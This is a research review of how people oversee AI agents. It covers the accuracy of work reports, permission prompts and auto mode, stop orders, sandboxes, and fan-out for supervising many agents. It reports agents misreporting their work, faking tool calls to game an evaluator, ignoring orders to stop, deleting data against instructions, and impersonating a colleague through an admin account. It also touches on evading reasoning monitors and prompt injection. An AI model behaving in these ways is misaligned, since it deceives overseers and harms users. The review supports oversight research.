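Developers mostly rely on quick checks of an agent's work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, who rarely watched an agent while it worked. They read the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimmed the rest for anything odd. Some trusted the agent when the subject was new to them. A few were much stricter, and one read and approved every line.

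These developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, and 12 of the 17 worked for the same company. Their shortcuts depend on the plan matching the work and the tests covering it, and both are harder to count on over a two-hour run.

### Newcomers using Operator and Manus

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, from September 2025, studied 31 people who had never used an agent. In hour-long video sessions, each participant thought aloud while attempting two of three tasks. The tasks were to plan a three-day holiday, make slides for a ten-minute talk, and budget $2,000 for personal or professional development. Participants used either Operator or Manus for each task. Manus is a general-purpose agent that shows a log of its actions, a view of its computer that the user can replay, and a checklist of progress.

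Participants generally managed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be doable, and most liked the products. *Why Johnny Can’t Use Agents* still identified five barriers:

- Participants didn't know what the agents could do or what a prompt would produce.
- The agents presumed trust, for example by asking for account logins before they had shown any competence.
- They didn't adapt to how closely each person wanted to be involved.
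- Communicating with them took too much effort, both in writing prompts and in reading the output.
- They often failed to recognise their own limits, and kept retrying things that couldn't work.

Manus produced log entries faster than people could read them and gave milestones the same format as trivial actions. Some participants ignored the log because they only wanted the result, some enjoyed watching it, and others found it exhausting. Even those who wanted to follow the work had trouble checking the agent's searches.

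Operator's much sparser display didn't solve the problem. When Operator ran into trouble, it generally froze without an error message, and many users didn't realise that anything had failed. Some blamed the website or themselves. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, may no longer have these faults, but Operator and Manus show that the amount of text an agent displays is a poor measure of how well it keeps users informed. Users needed to know about the few events that affected their task, including failures.

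### Finding errors in finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better displays help people catch an agent's mistakes. Its three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Magentic-UI's normal display includes the plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

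In the first study, participants ran three jobs at once. Of the attempts that finished, person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten lists of tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. In the failed pizza order, the agent added only two items to the cart, but the log listed three and the participant believed it.

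The second study tried three shorter displays of finished tasks. Flowchart drew the agent's steps as boxes and arrows. Citation gave a short written justification linked to screenshots. Specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick for each one completed, and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests. Participants then judged whether each answer was correct:

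| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on all answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

The comparison is rough because each display came with different tasks. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a process can look reasonable even when the agent has misread a web page. This may be why Flowchart did worst.

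For the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the full log and linked each one to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with a copy of the original, and half the answers in each set were wrong. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the original. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the difference came from two correct answers they rejected with the original.

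When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 without it. When they missed one, they were more confident in their mistake with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. With only 12 participants, these estimates are imprecise, and the time saving could be due to chance. Confidence may have risen because the researchers marked a requirement as met whenever the agent had recorded it as met, so a participant could see a green tick beside a false claim.

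### The accuracy of agents' reports

An agent's report on its work can be false even when it is short and clear. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports by coding agents with records of the agents' actions. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they supported. The reports came from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, so the share may differ inside companies.

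The researchers also examined 339 claims that agents had conceded were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them, and 69% of these overstated what the agent had achieved. Much of the work behind these claims was real. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong branch on a server. Another reported that its fix was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy version was the old one. Sorting out such a problem typically took three more messages from the user.

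In a more controlled test, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked agents running on 12 models to review collections of files, for instance to find security flaws in a billing service, and to report the scope of their review. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even by that standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. When they missed files, 80.4% of their reports were misleading. About two-thirds of the misleading reports claimed a complete review, and the rest didn't mention the missed files.

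Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. These rates don't apply to every job, because the researchers chose large, demanding collections when smaller ones didn't reliably produce the problem.

An agent can also make its work look better than it is without saying anything false. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes research agents that ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result for each dataset, mentioning the selection only in passing or not at all. When researchers removed improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

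Newer models seem to report more honestly on some tests. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a test by Anthropic in which 4.6% of Claude Fable 5's summaries of code work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. But Fable 5 gave a misleading account in 40 of its 100 runs in the file-review test, so a low rate of dishonesty on one kind of work is weak evidence that a model will report honestly on another.

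Studies of pull requests, which are proposals to merge code changes, are more favourable. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. Agents described individual commits better than people did, with a similarity score of 0.72 against 0.68, but summarised whole pull requests slightly worse, at 0.86 against 0.88. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally fit their changes.

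Similarity scores measure whether a description and the work it describes are about the same things, so they can miss a single false claim. In a user report paraphrased in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), an agent failed to update one of 15 files but reported that it had. A description of that work could score very well and still mislead the person relying on the missing change. Agents misreported their actions in 10.3% of the user reports the study analysed.

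### What displayed reasoning leaves out

Users can't check Claude's summary of its work against its original reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, they see only a summary of that reasoning, which a different model writes, and no setting returns the raw version. Developers who build their own products on the newest Claude models don't receive even the summary of the reasoning unless they ask for it.

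The raw reasoning can also omit what drove an answer. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites an experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which models that had used a hint mentioned it in fewer than 20% of cases. Those models are now old, but the problem remains. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra could evade monitors that read its reasoning, though the evidence comes mostly from tests that instructed it to try.

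*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that the agents it tested carried out the decisions they stated, but failed to draw the right conclusions from their own reasoning. Its measurements of unfaithful reasoning varied about tenfold depending on how the researchers extracted a decision from the text, so any single figure should be treated with caution.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) separates two kinds of mismatch: between what a model says it will do and what it does, and between the reasoning it states and the computation behind its answer. A user can look for the first kind in the action log but has no comparable record for the second. A plain statement such as "I will now delete the remote branches" is therefore more useful to a user than a paragraph of justification.

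### Feedback the agent doesn't write

Git finds which tracked files have changed by comparing them with an earlier version, so its list doesn't depend on the agent's account. A test program also reports a pass or a failure by running the code. Users can trust Git's list and the test results more than the agent's summary if they read the output directly and the agent can't alter it.

Users often see a measurement only as the agent reports it. In one case that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors and kept only the line of output showing that it had checked 236 files. The agent then reported "All clean", though the line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error. Agents have also tampered with records, so logs, like backups, are safest where the agent can't write to them. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's analysis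 of an incident in which agents tried to game an automated evaluator. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls.

Independent measurements are also narrow in scope. The 225 tests did pass, but they didn't show which branch received the work. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend checking each claim against the record that would settle it, such as the record of which version is running for a claim that a fix is live.

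Software can do some of this matching. The researchers built a detector with GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the agent's records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%.

### Ten minutes with a two-hour run

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to replace an outdated library for handling dates throughout a project. Two hours later, the agent has made 400 tool calls, displayed 100 words of reasoning for each, and changed 60 lines in each of 40 files. It reports in a 300-word summary that it replaced every use of the old library and that all tests pass.

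The programmer, who may have other agents to check, has ten minutes. Assume that it takes five seconds to read a log entry, a minute to read 240 words, and a minute to review ten lines of code properly. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the forms differ:

| Form | What ten minutes covers | What the programmer could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | 120 of 400 calls | Anything in the last 84 minutes of the run |
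| Displayed reasoning | 2,400 of 40,000 words | The other 94%, and influences the agent didn't state |
| Plan with progress marks | All of it, with nine minutes to spare | A step the agent marked as finished but did badly |
| Summary | All of it, with more than eight minutes to spare | Any false claim or omission |
| List of file changes | All 40 names, or 100 of 2,400 changed lines | Mistakes in the lines nobody read |
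| Test results | All of them, if the tests run quickly | Faults that no test covers, or tests the agent weakened |

Reviewing every changed line would take four hours, twice as long as the agent worked. The programmer can do better by checking the claims in the agent's summary. Searching the project for the old library's name takes seconds and shows whether any mention of it remains. The list of changed files wouldn't show a file the agent missed, because it contains only files the agent changed.

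The programmer can then start the tests personally and read the 40 file names while they run, looking for files unrelated to dates and for changes to the tests. That might leave six minutes, enough to review 60 lines, or one file. The best choice is probably the file where a wrong date would do the most harm, such as the one that calculates when customers' payments are due. A mistake in one of the other 39 files could still get through if no test covered it.

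## Approving, interrupting and limiting an agent's actions

Checking an agent's work afterwards can catch a wrong date before customers see it, but it can't undo a payment or the leak of a medical record. To prevent mistakes like those, the user has to step in earlier. Agent products offer four main ways to do this: permission prompts, plan approval, interruption, and limits that the user sets before the work begins.

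### What each means of control covers

A permission prompt asks the user to approve one action before the agent takes it. In Claude Code's manual mode, the program asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. With plan approval, the agent studies the job and proposes an approach, which the user accepts or rejects. A user can also interrupt the agent to stop it, redirect it or do the next steps by hand. Limits include sandboxes, which restrict the files and websites an agent can reach, and credentials that allow only certain actions.

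| Means | What the user decides | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Whether one action goes ahead | Step-level, if the user reads it |
| Plan approval | The approach, before work starts | Between step-level and goal-level |
| Stopping or redirecting | When the work halts or changes course | Goal-level |
| Takeover | Every action, until the user hands the job back | Step-level |
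| Limits set beforehand | What the agent can reach | Goal-level |

Most products combine these controls. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system whose agent has three settings. At "assist", the agent proposes changes and the user makes them. At "approve", it can edit the user's project folders freely but must ask before it submits a computing job or writes anywhere else. At "autopilot", it acts without asking. The designers kept the restriction on writing outside the project folders because such a write could change the agent's own permissions.

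### How people answer permission prompts

Many developers admit that they don't read permission requests carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them, and 20.6% that they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

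Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its requests for approval as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as reading secrets and running destructive commands. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference could be due to chance.

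Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

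An approval prompt usually shows a command but not its effect, which the user has to work out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

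People supervise agents better when the prompts are clear. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. About four in five refused to let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% refused to let it phone the airport. Unlike a programmer answering a fiftieth prompt in the middle of another job, participants had prompts that described each action in plain language and no other work to do.

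### Anthropic's comparison of people with auto mode

In auto mode, a second model checks the agent's actions and allows those it classifies as safe. If it blocks one, the agent usually looks for another way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains the most detailed evidence so far on how auto mode compares with human approval.

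Anthropic's usage data shows that people approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. Anthropic suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex. A high approval rate alone doesn't establish this, because most commands are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. A plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command does, and users may reject a plan just to get a small change. The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't show whether they reject the right ones. In the earlier experiment by He and colleagues, many participants trusted flawed plans that looked plausible.

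Anthropic then tested directly whether people notice danger. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

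The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and some of the drop may reflect which testers had long sessions.

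Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only data from users who had agreed to share it. A model graded the harm in each session. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

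Many users had already turned approval prompts off, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses them. Auto mode adds a check for those users, who previously had almost none.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic was studying its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't harm them. They might have read more carefully in their own code, although people who have answered thousands of prompts at work might read less carefully. The dangerous command was also meant to be obvious, which probably made it easier for auto mode to recognise than a command that merely goes further than the user wanted. An earlier version, which Anthropic had tested in March 2026 on 52 real cases of agents overstepping, let 17% through. The gap between people and auto mode is so wide that a fairer test would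 probably still find one, but it might be much smaller.

The production figures are weaker evidence. Flagged sessions aren't a random sample, and the figures don't show how often each mode led to a flag. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual sessions and 300 of the auto mode sessions. The published percentages would mean about six seriously harmful manual sessions and seven auto mode ones, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Users also choose their mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where a mistake is more likely to be serious. That alone could make manual sessions look more harmful.

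Outside firms ran some of the tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, and auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions for the agent in a web page or file. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But the latest Claude models gave in to an average of 0.09% of attempts even with approval prompts bypassed and no extra safeguards, so the test is weak evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

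In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Prompt injection worries him more than accidents do, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on it. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

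Despite its headline numbers, Anthropic still recommended in August that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In March it had called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" in such cases, and conceded that the mode was arguably a step back for anyone who already checked every action carefully.

### Automated review becomes the default

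Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview that users had to turn on. On August 14, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). Large companies and developers who use Claude through cloud services still had to opt in.

On October 22, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on those three plans, extending it beyond coding. According to the current manual, the default in recent versions of Claude Code no longer depends on the user's plan. Users can switch modes at any time. Some actions never get automatic approval in any mode, including those on the user's "ask" list. Anthropic says adopters also produce more, with about 25% more pull requests in business accounts.

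OpenAI released its own version, Auto-review, in April 2026. It examines only actions that would take Codex outside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Without Auto-review, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four and asked the user about the other three. They report that Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, but warn that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security".

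According to OpenAI's documentation, Auto-review changes who reviews a request without widening what the sandbox allows. Requests by Codex to operate an app on the user's screen still go to the user. Cursor has made a similar check the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's check blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption.

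### Whether control has passed to another model

These results can be read as showing that permission prompts fail, but not that direct control does. Shneiderman wanted users to initiate actions on objects they could see. With a permission prompt, users instead react to an action the agent chose, often without seeing what it would affect. Prompts keep the small steps of direct manipulation but lack the visible objects and feedback that made those steps useful. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about interfaces that have all three.

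The survey by Wu and colleagues supports this reading. Developers who inspected the changed lines of code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny. Of the developers surveyed, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to ask when instructions were ambiguous. An agent that asked only in these cases would interrupt much less often, and its questions would be about things developers care about.

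The opposite reading is that auto mode takes control from the user and gives it to a second model. That model judges whether each action fits what the user wanted, and the model's maker wrote most of the rules it applies. Users can't say exactly what auto mode will allow. Shneiderman does accept machines that overrule people, such as the reverse-thrust interlock on aircraft, but an interlock follows a fixed rule that a pilot can learn.

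Accountability is also less clear when a second model approves actions. A user who approves a deletion is responsible for it, at least formally. If the model approves it, responsibility could fall on the user who left auto mode on or the company that made it the default. Prompts didn't really settle this question either, because asking people to approve commands they can't understand makes them responsible without giving them much control.

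The second reading is right that auto mode ends step-level control over most actions. But users who approve nearly everything, and would catch only about one dangerous command in seven, lose little effective control. Users who read every prompt lose more, and if auto mode is the default, they are more likely to give up manual approval without deliberately choosing to. In auto mode, users keep goal-level control, which is useful only if the agent stops when told and stays within its limits.

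### Whether agents stop when told

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced users interrupt more often, even though they also approve more actions automatically. In Wu and colleagues' own survey, 65% of respondents had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, 51% because it changed more than they had asked, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

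A message telling an agent to stop may not work. Yan cites a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) asked agents to check a server's health, then ordered them to stop after their first or second command. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, kept going in all 40 runs, running about two and a half more commands on average. They never mentioned the order when it appeared in a command's output, and when it appeared in the conversation they acknowledged it every time but still finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs. These models are old, and newer ones may obey better, but the experiment shows that an agent can acknowledge an order to stop without following it.

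In tests of six models, all 120 runs stopped when the program around the model ended them as soon as the order to stop arrived. On the same task, the models stopped by themselves only 23% of the time. A stop button should therefore act on the program that carries out the tool calls instead of passing the model a request. Even then, it can't recall a command that has already reached another company's server. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so Crane would have had to be watching to have any chance of preventing it.

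Redirecting an agent is harder than stopping it because the model has to identify what changed. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on long web tasks in which the user added, revised or withdrew a request partway through. Even capable agents often continued on assumptions that no longer held. Refusing a permission prompt can cause similar confusion. A user who refuses one command for deleting a folder may want a safer one, or may want the agent to leave the folder alone. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let users indicate whether they are rejecting an action or the whole approach.

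### Limits set beforehand

A sandbox limits what an agent can do even when the agent doesn't cooperate or the user isn't paying attention. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a sandbox in which the user chooses which files and network addresses Claude's shell commands can reach, and the operating system enforces the choice. A command that tries to reach anything else fails, even if the agent has misunderstood its job. This sandbox covers only shell commands, so Claude's file-editing tools and connections to other services run outside it. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes similar limits on files and network access in Codex.

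Sandboxes are also inconvenient. Each new tool an agent needs may require more configuration, and Anthropic says that anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. Users respond by making exceptions that are too broad. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with the word "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it writes. Claude Code's auto mode ignores exceptions that broad and sends those commands to its automated check. This restores a review that the user had probably removed just to avoid prompts, though someone who made the exception deliberately might see it as another loss of control.

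Ordinary users might not set firm limits even when they can. In Yan's experiment, 35 participants wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They therefore still had to make most decisions when prompted, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw in those prompts. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions, compared with 59.6% for people who had to approve every action. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later than the other participants, so the groups weren't fully random. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 of the overreaching actions they covered.

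Companies can set stricter limits on an agent's credentials, since an agent can do only what its login permits. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* that Anthropic now lets companies run its managed agents on their own systems and keep the agents' credentials and session records there. This gives companies more control over where credentials are stored, but a token that can delete a database is still dangerous on a company's own systems. OpenAI describes combining these methods for its own staff's use of Codex, with technical boundaries around the agent, little friction for low-risk actions, and explicit decisions about riskier ones.

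At PocketOS, the deletion would have failed if the token had only been able to manage web addresses, whether or not a person or a second model had reviewed the command.

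## Supervising long runs and many agents at once

A token with narrow permissions can keep an agent from deleting a database, but a person still has to check whether the agent is solving the right problem. Someone who runs several agents can check only one at a time.

### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers faced the same difficulty two decades ago. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich proposed fan-out, which estimates how many robots one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention (neglect time) and how much attention it then needs before the person can leave it alone again (interaction time).

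fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a coding agent can work unattended for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. The fan-out is 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5. After spending 5 minutes on the first agent, the user can spend 5 minutes on each of four others before the first needs help again.

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood used a slightly different formula, dividing the time a robot is active by the interaction time. For an agent that is idle while the user deals with it, this gives 20 ÷ 5 = 4. The two answers are compatible, because a user with five agents in rotation has four working at any moment and one waiting for instructions.

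Olsen and Wood tested their formula by having people race to search mazes with simulated robots. People kept an average of 1.5 robots busy when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a path around the obstacles they could see. With fewer obstacles, people kept an average of 9.1 of the path-planning robots busy. The number of agents a person can manage therefore depends on the agents and the task as well as the person.

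### Errors and switching costs

Five is an upper limit. Olsen and Wood point out that interaction time includes deciding which robot needs help and remembering what it was doing, and both take longer as the number of robots grows. They also found that robots ran unattended for less time in use than when the researchers tested them alone. People stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) confirms that the two most common formulas overestimate how many robots a person can handle, and finds that the error grows the more the person misjudges what the robots can do.

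Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine spends waiting for help:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

This counts waiting as if the person had spent that time on the machine, so it is only a rough correction. Some invented but modest delays show how quickly it lowers the estimate for the coding agent:

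| What happens | Calculation | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| No delays | 20 ÷ 5 + 1 | 5 |
| The user needs 2 minutes to recall what each agent was doing | 20 ÷ 7 + 1 | 3.9 |
| Each agent also sits idle for 3 minutes before the user notices | 20 ÷ 10 + 1 | 3 |
| Errors also force the user to step in after 10 minutes instead of 20 | 10 ÷ 10 + 1 | 2 |

Cummings and Mitchell measured such delays with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated military aircraft. The aircraft flew themselves, and the operators changed the plan when something unexpected happened. Waits averaged 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another aircraft and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed the problem. Including the waits cut the estimated number of aircraft one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software helped. The reduction was smallest when the software armed and fired weapons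 unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

One version of the software made matters worse by highlighting upcoming busy periods and suggesting schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked aircraft that needed their attention. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are imprecise, but the same problems occur with coding agents. *ParallelPilot* (2026) lists missed requests for input, scattered signs of progress and burdensome switching among the difficulties of running several agents at once, and proposes a dashboard that shows which agents are waiting.

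### How people used Claude Code in early 2026

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how long people let Claude Code run on its own. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled.

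By the simple formula, someone who takes 45 seconds to read and answer a typical turn could handle two agents. If turns lasted 45 minutes and each needed five minutes of attention, the same person could handle ten.

But a longer turn doesn't necessarily mean a more capable agent. Olsen and Goodrich noted that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, and a slow model would likewise lengthen turns. Anthropic's researchers found that the longest turns grew steadily rather than jumping with each new model. They suggest that users were becoming more trusting and ambitious, and that the product was improving. They also conclude, partly from a comparison with METR's time horizons, that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. However, those time horizons don't measure how long an agent runs.

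Users supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions, users did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

The study also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that other developers had built on Claude. Claude judged from the text around each call that a human was involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. When the researchers checked by hand, they found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none but almost never missed it. So probably at least a third of calls on complex tasks had no human involved.

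The figures cover only one company's models, and software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls. Anthropic couldn't see whether customers reviewed an agent's work elsewhere, or whether some of the riskiest actions were only tests. The comparison by experience includes only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was averaging about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from others from the start.

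### Later signs of scarce attention

The February approval figures also date from before auto mode became the default. By June, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. Employees responded with "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents and building tools to see what they are doing. The share of meta-work rose from 10% to 22%, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

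Accounts of the study differ on how long agents waited for people. The Korean summary says that waiting for human input took up about 80% of the time in interactive sessions, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, applies the 80% figure to session delays. If the summary is right, agents in those sessions waited about four minutes for every minute they worked, though people may have left some sessions open. The six-to-one ratio is therefore not a measured fan-out, because it shows how much agents ran and not how many of them anyone supervised adequately.

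Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents and wants large swarms outlawed. He gives no measurement for that number, and the fan-out formula suggests it would vary with the work. But his objection to swarms is hard to dismiss. OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematics problem. Spending five minutes on each would take one person almost 35 days without sleep. Nobody can supervise that many agents individually, so any human control has to apply to the group's aim, limits and results.

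### What 0.8% means for a single run

Anthropic's February study classified only 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each call independently had that chance, a run of 1,000 calls would contain eight irreversible actions on average, and almost certainly at least one.

Calls within a run aren't independent, however. Suppose ten runs make 100 calls each and contain eight irreversible actions between them:

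| How the eight actions fall | Runs with at least one | Most in any run |
|---|---|---|
| One each in eight runs | 8 of 10 | 1 |
| All in one run | 1 of 10 | 8 |

The average is 0.8% either way. In the second case, nine users have nothing to worry about and the tenth has an agent that sends eight emails. The February study can't distinguish these cases, because it examined each call separately and had no reliable way to link calls into runs. Agents that make many calls, such as coding agents that edit the same files repeatedly, also account for more of its sample. An agent that mainly answers customers could have a much higher rate.

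The percentage also gives every irreversible action the same weight, so sending a polite email counts as much as deleting a company's only backup. A user deciding whether to leave an agent alone for an hour would learn more from a list of the irreversible actions its tools and login allow.

### Where errors enter long runs

Supervisors with little time need to know when to look. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude read the complete records of 95 failed multi-agent runs and identify the earliest error that led to each failure.

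In half the measurable runs, the original error occurred before 18% of the run was over. The median gap between that error and its visible result was 67% of the run. Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of the original errors, and another 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a check that the agent had never made.

Wang and colleagues give an example of this problem. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent, which was logged in as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 steps reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes. A dashboard would have shown an agent waiting for a colleague, so a supervisor with four other agents would have had little reason to investigate.

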